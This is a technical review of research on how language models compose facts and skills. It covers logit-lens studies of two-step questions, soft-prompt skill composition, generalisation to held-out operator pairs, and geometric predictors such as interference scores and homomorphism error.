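Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see whether a model computes the intermediate value on the way to its answer. A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to activations from earlier layers. If "Elvis" gets a high score in a middle layer, the activation there encodes the singer in the form the model uses to output words.

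The measure is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the intermediate value has the highest score, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the highest reciprocal rank across the question's tokens at each layer, then used the highest across layers to measure how strongly the intermediate value appeared overall. In some tasks the steps also work in the other order, so they looked for *g*(*x*) as well as *f*(*x*).

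The logit lens uses no trained probe, so it could miss the singer if the model encodes it along directions that a trained probe would find. Khandelwal and Pavlick got broadly similar results with another decoding method, which inserts the activation into a separate prompt and runs it through the model's later layers.

They focused on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to study. One task was to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, so that "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". The English antonym appeared clearly in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the lens showed no sign of the director, even when the year was right. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first route compositional and the second direct. 82% of examples fell clearly on one side, scoring either below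 0.1 or at least 0.5.

Both routes produced correct answers, and the strength of the intermediate value explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. Within a single task, the intermediate value was often readable even when the answer was wrong, so the model can find it and still fail to complete the second step. Averaged over all tasks, the value looked weaker in wrong answers than in right ones, but this difference seems to come mostly from the mix of tasks.

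An intervention gave some evidence that the model uses the intermediate value. The researchers took an activation from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that translated a second word's antonym into Spanish. The model became much less likely to give the second word's antonym in Spanish and somewhat more likely to give the first word's antonym in Spanish. This is expected if the activation carries the antonym and later layers translate it. In arithmetic, however, the same procedure mainly carried over the first run's final answer, which doesn't show that the model used an intermediate value.

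The best predictor of the route was a simple relation between the model's input and output vectors. Every token has an embedding, *e*, which feeds the first layer, and an unembedding, *u*, which the model compares with its final activation to score that token as output. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector *v* such that

*u*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) ≈ *e*(*x*) + *v*

They fitted *v* on 100 examples and measured how closely the formula's output matched the direction of the correct vector on the others. Tasks with a better fit showed weaker signs of an intermediate value. The fit explained 65% of the variation in these signs across tasks in the 3-billion-parameter model, and an average of 66% in the five models tested. With the other decoding method, it explained only 30%.

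Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training can make a two-step function as basic to the model as a single fact, so the model can skip the intermediate value. But a correlation over a dozen tasks doesn't show that the geometry determines whether the model computes that value. A single shift could also fit films and birth years fairly well just because the vectors for years are similar, even if it didn't match each film to the right year. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the compositional route to generalise better to new combinations, but they didn't test this.

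### Correct answers without a recoverable rule

In the direct route, the model answers correctly but the variable cannot be found, which is the reverse of a model failing to use a readable variable. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) reports a similar mismatch, but it tests recovery by asking the model to state the rule behind a set of examples, not by probing its activations.

Each example listed seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a yes-or-no label determined by a hidden rule. For instance, the label might be yes only if the second attribute is high and the fifth is low or medium. Other rules required at least one condition, or at least some number of conditions, to hold. Four frozen instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, received 100 or 200 examples and then either labelled new cases or stated the rule.

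The models labelled 67% to 83% of new cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to new cases, accuracy was only 50% to 63%. No model named exactly the right set of attributes. On average, the stated rules included 6.6 to 7.5 attributes, nearly all of them. When both were tested on the same cases, the stated rules mislabelled 32% to 39% of the cases that the models had labelled correctly.

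The examples were sufficient to determine the rule, so ambiguity cannot explain the errors. Difficulty in applying the rule cannot explain them either, because the models were much more accurate when given the correct rule. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one family of rules. Training it only to state rules raised its success rate at stating them from 0% to 96%, but its accuracy in labelling new cases fell from 64% to chance. Training it on both tasks brought the scores to 97% and 98%. A model can therefore learn to state a rule without being able to use it to label cases directly, and can also learn to label cases without being able to state the rule.

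The frozen models may never have inferred the rules. They could have labelled each new case by its similarity to the examples, a shortcut that Mittal and colleagues tried to block with their bottleneck. Alternatively, some attributes of the rule may have been readable in the activations even though the models could not state them. A probe for which attributes matter would help separate these possibilities.

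### An intermediate value that arrives too late

When the intermediate value is readable but the final answer is wrong, the value may have appeared at the wrong depth. A standard transformer runs its layers once, in order, and each layer has its own weights. Suppose layers 12 to 18 of a model can look up birth years. If the question names Elvis Presley, the name is available to those layers. If the question names only one of his songs, and the model does not identify the singer until layer 20, layers 12 to 18 have already run and cannot look up his birth year.

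Biran and colleagues (2024) proposed this account in *Hopping Too Late*. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, summarise it as saying that pretrained models resolve the intermediate entity in early layers and carry out the second step only later. Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and reran the model from there. This corrected up to 66% of the answers the model had got wrong. In those cases, the model evidently had the information and could complete the second step when it had more layers available.

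Another 2024 study, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that small transformers trained from scratch similarly carried out the first step in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers. A fact used in the second step must therefore be available in the upper layers, but the model may never store it there if training presents the fact only on its own. A transformer that reuses the same weights at different depths avoids this problem, and in the study it could combine facts that the standard one could not.

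### What the training data must contain

Venuto and Venuto tested whether a change in the training data could have the same effect. They trained an eight-layer transformer, similar to GPT-2, on an artificial world of 200 entities with 20 facts each. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-step questions used only 95% of the facts. They tested the model on two-step questions about the remaining 5%.

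This test is stricter than the lending grid, where each name and role appears in several training pairings, because the tested facts had never been part of any two-step training question. Earlier work had shown that, with very long training, such models can learn to answer new pairings of facts that appeared in other two-step training questions. With the ordinary training data, accuracy on facts that had not appeared in any stayed near zero.

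Venuto and Venuto then added a second version of every fact, in which a meaningless placeholder token moved the relation to the position it would have as the second step of a question. The new examples contained no two-step questions, but the model eventually answered all the questions about unpractised facts correctly.

They also tested which parts of this change were necessary. When only the unpractised facts had the new format, the model failed on them. It needed the practised facts in that format too, which may have linked what it had learned from two-step questions to the unpractised facts. Giving the new format to only some of the unpractised facts partly worked, but it did not help in a larger version of the artificial world. Without any two-step questions in training, the model could not combine even the practised facts.

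The architecture therefore did not make the original failure unavoidable. The result is also relevant to McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that a network may develop a systematic code only for pairings it was trained on. Here, the model needed the parts of the missing combinations in a suitable form, but not the combinations themselves. Venuto and Venuto tested only two-step questions in an artificial world and do not expect this format to transfer directly to ordinary language.

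Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask more generally which new combinations the training data support. They start with a learner trained only on complete questions and answers. "Heartbreak Hotel" and "Jailhouse Rock" are both Elvis Presley songs. Suppose the training data give the same birth year and birthplace for the singer of each song. If the data also give the singer's year of death for "Heartbreak Hotel", the learner can treat the songs as interchangeable and give the same year for "Jailhouse Rock".

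Two parts of an input are functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training data and produce the same output in every context they share. The two songs share two contexts, so here *k* can be as high as 2. The coverage of a dataset includes its training inputs and every input the learner can reach from them by repeatedly substituting equivalent parts. According to the coverage principle, a learner that generalises only by substitution has no basis for answering inputs outside the coverage.

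Chang and colleagues tested the idea on two-step tasks of the form

*t* = *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*₁, *x*₂), *x*₃)

Each input was one of 50 tokens, and random tables defined *f*₁ and *f*₂. GPT-2 models were trained from scratch on 10,000 examples. All the test questions built from familiar steps were within coverage at *k* = 1, but covered combinations can still be hard to learn. The models quickly learned those with many shared contexts, while those with the weakest evidence lagged behind even after long training.

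Accuracy outside coverage stayed at 2%, the rate expected from guessing. This part of the result is less informative, because each of these questions used an entry of a random table that never occurred in training, so no learner could have worked it out. The principle also allows other kinds of generalisation, such as using the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or reusing one operation in different positions.

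For two-step tasks, Chang and colleagues derive that the number of training examples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens requires at least four times as many examples. Their experimental results were consistent with this, and a model 20 times larger needed no less data. Training the model to write out the intermediate value reduced the data needed.

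Tasks became harder when one input affected the answer in more than one way, for example by determining the intermediate value and also entering the second step directly. The models then represented the same intermediate value differently in different contexts, which Chang and colleagues argue can prevent methods such as the logit lens from detecting it. In such tasks, failing to detect an intermediate value is therefore weak evidence that the model reached the answer without computing one.

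### Separately learned skills on a frozen model

The models in these experiments had learned the functions during training. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) instead added new functions to frozen models with soft prompts, which are learned vectors that go into the model alongside the input, where words would normally go. The researchers trained 20 vectors for each skill.

Six of the skills transformed strings of digits. For example, shifting 26647378 to the left gives 66473782, and swapping neighbouring digits then gives 66747328. Another six edited a name or a total in a short record. Before the experiment, the digit models had been trained further on a set of basic digit operations. Each new digit skill was trained next to those operations but never next to another new skill.

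To combine skills A and B, the researchers placed both blocks before the input *x* and checked whether the model returned B(A(*x*)). They specified the skills and their order, so the model did not have to choose them. For comparison, they ran the model twice, first with A on *x* and then with B on the output of A. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Frozen model | One call | Two calls |
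|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4 | 100.0 |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3 | 99.9 |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 88.2 |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 99.0 |

The 88.2% includes a set of skills in which one had failed to learn its task. Without that set, two-call accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter digit model was 98.1%, so weak individual skills do not explain the gap. But using two calls gives the model more computation and turns the intermediate result into ordinary text. The comparison shows that the skills work in sequence, but not which of these advantages explains the gap.

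In a control test, the new skills did combine with the basic digit operations that had been present in their training. Median accuracy in one call was 100% in both orders on all four digit models, although some combinations were less reliable on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This rules out the explanation that the models cannot apply two operations in one call. But the model had learned the basic operations in its own training, and the new skills had also been trained alongside them. The control cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

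The earlier *Skill Neologisms* reported that independently trained skills could combine without further training. *When Skills Fail to Compose* replicated its procedure and found that accuracy depended heavily on the order of the skills. It was 12.5% to 13.6% in one order and 44.0% to 89.8% in the other, so an average over both orders can hide how unreliable a combination is.

### Why a skill fails next to another

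Distance alone is one cause of failure. When the researchers left 20 empty positions between a skill's block and the digits, the skill's effect nearly disappeared in 63 of 66 cases. They then retrained the skills with random or neutral material inserted in half the examples. On the smallest digit model, the retrained skills tolerated such material well and were perfect on their own, but their median accuracy in combination was 0.3%.

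To test whether another skill's block does more harm than the number and length of its vectors would explain, the researchers replaced it with random vectors matched on both. On the two smaller Qwen digit models, the first skill still worked with the random block but failed with the trained one in 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs. On the other two models, this happened in only 9 and 12 pairs, mostly because the random block was harmful too.

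In the most revealing test, the researchers trained each skill alongside other learned skills, whose blocks stayed fixed. They then replaced those partner blocks with new ones trained independently to perform the same operations. They planned this replacement test only after seeing earlier results, and ran it on two models. Every new block was at least 90% accurate on its own. The table gives median accuracy in combination, in per cent.

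| Partner in the test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Same block as in training | 98.0 | 95.3 |
| New block for the same operation | 12.7 | 0.5 |
| Block for an operation held out of training | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The skill seems to have adapted to the particular vectors beside it, because equally accurate blocks for the next operation were not interchangeable. They should have been if the skill had learned to pass its result to whatever operation came next. High accuracy on the training pairs therefore did not establish a general ability to combine operations, even familiar ones.

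Repairing a failed pair had similar limits. Training one skill's block on eight examples of the combination improved the combination but often destroyed the skill, whose median accuracy alone fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%. Also training on the skill's original task kept this median at 88.9% or higher, but took twice as many examples. In one set of skills on the smallest model, a repair with 256 examples for each training pair reached 90.4% on those pairs. On pairs whose first skill was left out of the repair, accuracy was only 10.4%, compared with 5.7% without any repair.

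The wrong answers give few clues to the cause. In the digit tasks, they matched B(*x*), the result of the second operation alone, more often than A(*x*), but most matched neither. In the record tasks, the earlier edit was more likely to survive than the later one.

Interventions inside the model were also inconclusive. Inserting activations from a successful run raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, so some failures were reversible, but no single location worked across skills. Replacing selected activations with their average changed none of 32 cases, and blocking the model's attention to the second skill in early layers restored none of 22. Blocking it in all layers also failed to restore the first skill's effect, but this recreates the empty gap that can suppress a skill by itself. The researchers conclude that they did not identify a shared mechanism. They also did not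 test whether A(*x*) was readable from the activations, so the intermediate result may have been missing, or present but unusable.

### A held-out pair of operators

Transformers can sometimes combine familiar operations in a new pairing when the whole network is trained for the task. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of operators applied to whole numbers from 0 to 63. The seven operators, including OR, AND and exclusive-or (XOR), work on the numbers' binary digits. Training covered 48 of the 49 ordered pairs, and the test used the missing one. Gray repeated this with each pair left out in turn.

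The model received five numbers, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *u*. The first four satisfied

(*a* op₁ *b*) op₂ *c* = *d*

and the model had to infer the two operators from them. It then had to write out *a* op₁ *b* = *e* and *e* op₂ *u* = *f*. For the input 13, 10, 20, 23 and 8, the only pair that fits is XOR followed by OR, since 13 XOR 10 is 7 and 7 OR 20 is 23. The correct output therefore gives 7 for *e* and, since 7 OR 8 is 15, 15 for *f*.

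The lending grid, which has seven rows and seven columns, uses this design. Across the 49 versions of the experiment, accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. Accuracy on the pairs used in training was 88% to 94%. The best method that predicts from the similarity of the input numbers averaged only 4.3%, and a nearest-neighbour method never got a held-out case right.

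The training data contained enough information for far better results. Gray reports that, on seven of the held-out pairs, a method that first estimated each operator's table from the training examples and then tried every pair scored at least 99%. The transformer did worst on pairs of closely related operators, such as NAND followed by NOR, where the training examples give less help in telling the operators apart.

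In another version, the model had to name the operators without writing out the calculation, and accuracy on the four pairs studied in detail fell sharply.

| Held-out pair | Calculation written out (%) | Operators only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2 | 29.1 |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3 | 14.5 |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4 | 33.3 |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2 | 6.1 |

The results also varied between training runs. For NAND followed by OR, three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 37.0%, 47.6% and 78.6%.

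One attention head seems to matter more for the new pair than for familiar ones. In the model not trained on XOR followed by OR, switching off this head lowered accuracy on that pair from 69% to 47%, but on the training pairs by only 1.7 points. Gray also changed the input numbers to fit a different second operator. The model identified the new operator in 77% to 100% of cases, which suggests that it infers each operator from the relevant numbers instead of recognising the pair as a whole.

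Gray's other experiment is stronger evidence against similarity as the explanation. A two-layer transformer learned to predict rows of black and white cells in which each new cell was the exclusive-or of three cells above it. Gray never scored the model's predictions for one of the eight possible patterns of three cells. Changing any one cell reverses the correct answer, so the most similar patterns all have the opposite answer. With long training, the model still learned the missing answer in 47 of 60 runs. It did receive indirect evidence, because a wrong prediction for that pattern led to errors in later rows, which Gray scored.

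These models are tiny, and Gray presents the results as proof that a transformer can generalise in this way, not as evidence that large language models do. The results are also consistent with the failures of the soft prompts, because training in Gray's experiments could adjust every weight so that the two operators worked together, whereas the soft-prompt skills had to work in a model with frozen weights.

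## Predicting composition from the geometry of activations

Gray's small transformers did far better on some held-out pairs of operators than on others. Recovering a variable does not help much to distinguish such cases, because the variable can be equally readable in combinations that succeed and combinations that fail. Another property of the activations, such as the angle between two concepts' vectors, might distinguish them better, if researchers can measure it before running the model on the combination.

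A reliable prediction would save work. For example, professionally translating a test set into Russian is expensive, so a developer would like to know beforehand which facts a model is likely to get wrong in Russian. A reliable prediction would also be a clue to how models compose, though not proof, because a third factor could affect both the geometry and the accuracy.

### Compositional interference

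In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use superposition, the overlap of feature directions, to predict where a model will fail to combine concepts. They hypothesize that the model's later layers separate overlapping features less well than an ideal readout could, so the model fails more often when it has to combine concepts whose vectors overlap.

When two concept vectors overlap, separating them can amplify noise, as a made-up example shows. Suppose "jump" is (1, 0) and "twice" is (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. When both concepts are active, the activation is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Reading "jump" along its own vector gives 1.6 instead of 1, because "twice" adds 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) correct this by giving 1 for "jump" and 0 for "twice", but they have length 1.25, so they make random noise in the reading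 25% larger. In general, the noise is multiplied by 1/√(1 − cos²), which is 1 for orthogonal vectors and about 3.2 when the cosine is 0.95.

The compositional interference score summarises the overlap among the *n* vectors in a combination:

CI = max over *i* of (1/*n*) Σⱼ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|

For each vector *a*ᵢ, the formula averages the absolute values of the cosines between *a*ᵢ and all *n* vectors, including *a*ᵢ itself, which contributes a cosine of 1. The score is the largest of these averages. "Jump" and "twice" score (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. Two orthogonal concepts would score 0.5, and two identical ones would score 1.

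With two concepts, the score depends only on the angle between them. Adding a third concept orthogonal to both lowers the score to (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or about 0.53, even though "jump" and "twice" overlap as much as before. The fairest comparisons are therefore between combinations with the same number of vectors.

In a large language model, activations cluster by type of prompt or task, and what a cluster's activations share can hide the differences between concepts. We therefore need to subtract the cluster's mean from each activation before computing the angles. Suppose two activations are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), where the 10 reflects only the type of prompt. Their cosine is 0.99. If the cluster's mean is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal. Lu and colleagues call this step mean-centring.

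### SCAN commands

The first experiments used SCAN, a 2018 benchmark by Lake and Baroni in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands, always with 100,000 training examples in total. The models' activations had 8, 12, 32 or 64 entries. To get each concept's vector, they averaged the activations at its word across the commands containing that word.

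Models trained on more of the commands had concept vectors closer to orthogonal and were more accurate. The wider training could explain both, so comparisons within a single model are more informative. The table shows six of the models. The correlation compares a command's interference score with whether the model got the command right, so it should be negative if the hypothesis is right. The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when ranking commands from most to least interference puts the failures near the top. A random ranking would score about the failure rate.

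| Activation entries | Commands in training | Accuracy | Correlation | Detection score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 70.3% | −0.283 | 0.459 | 0.297 |
| 64 | 4% | 79.2% | −0.219 | 0.319 | 0.209 |
| 8 | 8% | 46.8% | −0.121 | 0.572 | 0.532 |
| 64 | 8% | 95.7% | −0.176 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| 32 | 16% | 98.3% | −0.045 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 32% | 95.0% | −0.140 | 0.089 | 0.051 |

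The ranking was better than a random order in all 11 models for which they report this test. They leave out models with too few failures or successes. But the relationship is weak for individual commands. The strongest correlation, −0.283, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in whether a command succeeds. Models trained on 64% or 80% of the commands were nearly always right, and most of their correlations were close to zero, with a few slightly positive.

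Longer commands are harder, so the score might just track length. The trend mostly persisted among commands with the same number of concepts. It was weaker for commands with only two concepts, which are the closest match to a single new pairing on the lending grid. Many failures on these two-concept commands looked like confusion about the operator, such as three jumps for "jump twice".

SCAN's training data are fully known, so Lu and colleagues could also compare the score with how often a command's concepts occurred in training and how often they occurred together. Interference correlated most strongly with accuracy in 11 of 13 settings. However, both frequency measures correlated negatively with accuracy, so commands made of more familiar parts were slightly more often wrong. These measures may have reflected something else, such as length, which makes them fairly weak baselines.

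The researchers also tested whether the training data alone determine the ranking. They trained many models on identical data with different random seeds and kept the 75 that still made enough errors. For each model, they ranked all 75 models' interference scores by how well those scores detected that model's failures, from worst (1) to best (75). A model's own scores had an average rank of 42.07, compared with 38 expected by chance (*p* = 0.008). The geometry thus contains a little information specific to each model. Another model's scores were often just as good, which suggests that much of the signal comes from what the models share.

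### Two-step questions and facts in other languages

Lu and colleagues then applied the score to frozen pretrained models, mainly the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used 26 sets of two-step questions, most of them from Khandelwal and Pavlick, and kept only questions for which the model answered each step correctly when asked separately. To score "birth year of the author of *1984*", they compared the activations at the end of "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". Using the score this way requires already knowing the intermediate answer, in this case George Orwell.

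The second task was to recall facts in ten languages other than English. The researchers treated this as combining a fact with a language. They took the fact's vector from the English version of the question, and represented the language with a set of orthogonal directions that captured 99% of the variation in activations on ordinary text in that language. The table includes four of the ten languages.

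| Model | Task | Correlation | Detection score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Two-step questions | −0.210 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo 7B | Two-step questions | −0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Two-step questions | −0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Facts in Dutch | −0.288 | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Facts in Japanese | −0.267 | 0.697 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Facts in Korean | −0.088 | 0.769 | 0.710 |
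| Llama 3.2 3B | Facts in Chinese | −0.081 | 0.650 | 0.587 |

The main text gives a much stronger correlation for the two-step questions, −0.855. The researchers got this figure by grouping the questions by interference and comparing the groups' average accuracies, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. It shows a clear overall trend, but the −0.210 in the table better indicates how well the score predicts whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

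The result depends heavily on mean-centring. Without it, the correlation for Llama's two-step questions was +0.178, and the detection score fell to 0.778, slightly below the failure rate. Within each pairing of clusters, higher interference still went with lower accuracy. But the pairings differed in their typical interference and accuracy, which hid the trend when the researchers pooled all the questions. They identified Llama's clusters by inspecting plots of its activations, which leaves room for judgement. For OLMo and Qwen they used an automatic clustering method, and the correlations also had the predicted sign.

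The method also needs some results from composed questions, because the researchers chose the layer that predicted failures best on 10% of the examples, usually one near the middle of the network. A developer can therefore rank untested combinations only after testing the model on a sample of similar ones.

For OLMo and Qwen, the questions with the highest scores were not the hardest. Lu and colleagues suggest that some overlap may be constructive, as when related concepts support each other. In two further models tested on multilingual facts, the ranking beat the failure rate in 19 of 20 combinations of language and model. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text and may retrieve some facts in Chinese directly, in which case the angle to the English fact would be irrelevant.

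Predictions for whole topics, such as national capitals in Japanese, were less reliable. On held-out facts, the rank correlation between a topic's interference and its accuracy was significant in only five of the ten languages and was slightly positive in Vietnamese.

The main remaining confound is how well the model has learned each fact. A fact that appears often in the training text, and in many languages, may be easier to combine with other things and may also have a more distinctive activation. Keeping only questions whose separate steps the model answers correctly removes facts it hasn't learned, but the remaining facts can still differ in how well it learned them. The frequency comparison on SCAN cannot settle this for pretrained models. OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could make the same comparison for that model.

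### Linear readability before fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze (2026) report a much stronger correlation in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, which studies what models learn from fine-tuning. They start from a relation a model already knows, such as the one between a place and its continent. They assign each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tune the model on the animals for some of the places. The training prompts present the animals as emblems in a fictional book and never mention continents. They then test whether a model that has learned that Paris has the crab also gives the crab to Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

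Before fine-tuning, they measure how well a linear probe can read the original relation from the pretrained model. The probe uses the activation *h* at the last token of the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in". It first reduces *h* to 16 numbers:

*z*ₖ = *v*ₖ · (*h* − *μ*) / *σ*ₖ

Here *μ* is the mean activation, *v*ₖ is the *k*-th leading direction of variation and *σ*ₖ is the standard deviation along it. A linear classifier then predicts the continent from these numbers. The researchers choose the layer and test the probe by cross-validation within the fine-tuning subjects, so neither step uses places such as Munich. The readability score is the probe's accuracy, with every answer weighted equally, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

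The study compared this score with recall, which is how often the pretrained model itself picks the right continent. It covered 70 relations and 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the range of correlations across the models, and the last column shows the correlation that remains after controlling for the other predictor.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy on new subjects | After controlling for the other |
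|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A model can therefore recall a relation well even if that relation is not a good basis for learning something new. Every fine-tuned model learned its training subjects perfectly, so the differences do not come from incomplete training. When Mehri and Schütze controlled together for recall, the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects and the subjects' frequency in a large text collection, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. In the smallest model, it hardly changed when they reassigned the labels at random or replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories.

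The errors fit the same account. If a fine-tuned model gives Munich the zebra, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong labels back in this way and compared them with several possible explanations, splitting the credit when more than one matched. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. For the pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. The fine-tuned models made the probe's mistakes more often than chance, but most of their errors came from something else.

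Part of the correlation is less surprising because the two measures are similar tasks. The probe learns to sort some subjects by continent and then sorts others. The fine-tuned model does the same, except that its answers are animals and all its weights can change. Anything that makes the sorting easier will raise both scores. For instance, if surnames often reveal a person's native language, a classifier given only the spelling could do well. Mehri and Schütze excluded two relations about spelling, but their controls don't include a text-only baseline.

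The study also does not test composition in a frozen model, because fine-tuning changes all the weights. In addition, it tests subjects that were absent from the fine-tuning data, which on the lending grid would be like adding a new name instead of holding out a single cell. The results show which existing knowledge a model can extend through training, but not which combinations it can already handle.

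### Homomorphism error and training against it

Lu and colleagues varied the training data and Mehri and Schütze varied the labels, but neither study changed the geometry directly to see whether accuracy would change with it. An and Du (2026) tried this in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, using small transformers trained from scratch on SCAN-like commands.

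A homomorphism is a map that preserves an operation. The logarithm is a familiar example, because it turns multiplication into addition: log(*xy*) = log *x* + log *y*. An and Du ask whether a network's activations preserve composition in a similar way, so that the activation of a whole expression follows from the activations of its parts. Homomorphism error measures the departure from this:

HE = average of ‖Φ(*e*₁ ∘ *e*₂) − Φ(*e*₁) ⋆ Φ(*e*₂)‖²

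Φ(*e*) is the activation for expression *e*, and *e*₁ ∘ *e*₂ is the composed expression. The researchers fitted an operation, ⋆, to predict the activation of the composed expression as closely as possible. They tried three kinds of operation, from a linear map to a small neural network, and averaged the errors. They measured the error separately for modifiers, as in "jump twice", and for sequences, as in "look then walk".

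The main study inserted between 0 and 15 meaningless words into the training commands and tested the models on commands without them. With more noise, accuracy fell from about 47% to 42% and the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, while the error for sequences hardly changed. A curve fitted to average accuracy and average modifier error across the noise levels had an *R*² of 0.73.

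The fit is close, but it covers only 16 noise levels and a range of about five percentage points in accuracy. The noise could also have caused both changes independently. In the other experiments, making the network deeper affected neither measure much. Models trained only on commands with a single action had higher error and lower accuracy than the rest, but their training data contained no sequences.

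The test commands contained 5 to 12 actions, while the noise study's training commands contained at most two. Handling much longer commands is a different problem from combining two familiar parts for the first time.

To test for a causal effect, An and Du added the modifier error to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + *λ* · HE

The penalty applies at two of the network's four layers, and *λ* sets its strength. Compared with ordinary training at the same noise levels and random seeds, the penalty reduced the modifier error (*p* = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and raised accuracy on the longer commands (*p* = 0.023). The second *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but it does not measure how large the gain was.

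This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers chose which models received the penalty. It shows that adding the penalty helped, but not that it helped by making the activations more compositional. The penalty also gives the network additional batches of modifier phrases and restricts its activations in a general way. Comparing it with a similarly strong penalty unrelated to composition would help separate these effects.

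The result is harder to interpret because An and Du define the target activation for "jump twice" as the average of the activations at "jump" and "twice". In the version used for training, the fitted operation receives both activations as input, so averaging them would give an error of zero in any network, however well it composes. The sequence error has the same problem, since its target is also the average of the two parts. A low error may partly reflect how well the researchers fitted the operation, or how small the activations are.

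A stricter experiment could penalise the overlap between a few chosen pairs of concepts during training and leave other pairs in the same network unpenalised. If only those chosen pairs became easier to combine, and each concept remained equally easy to handle on its own, general effects of the penalty could not explain the improvement.
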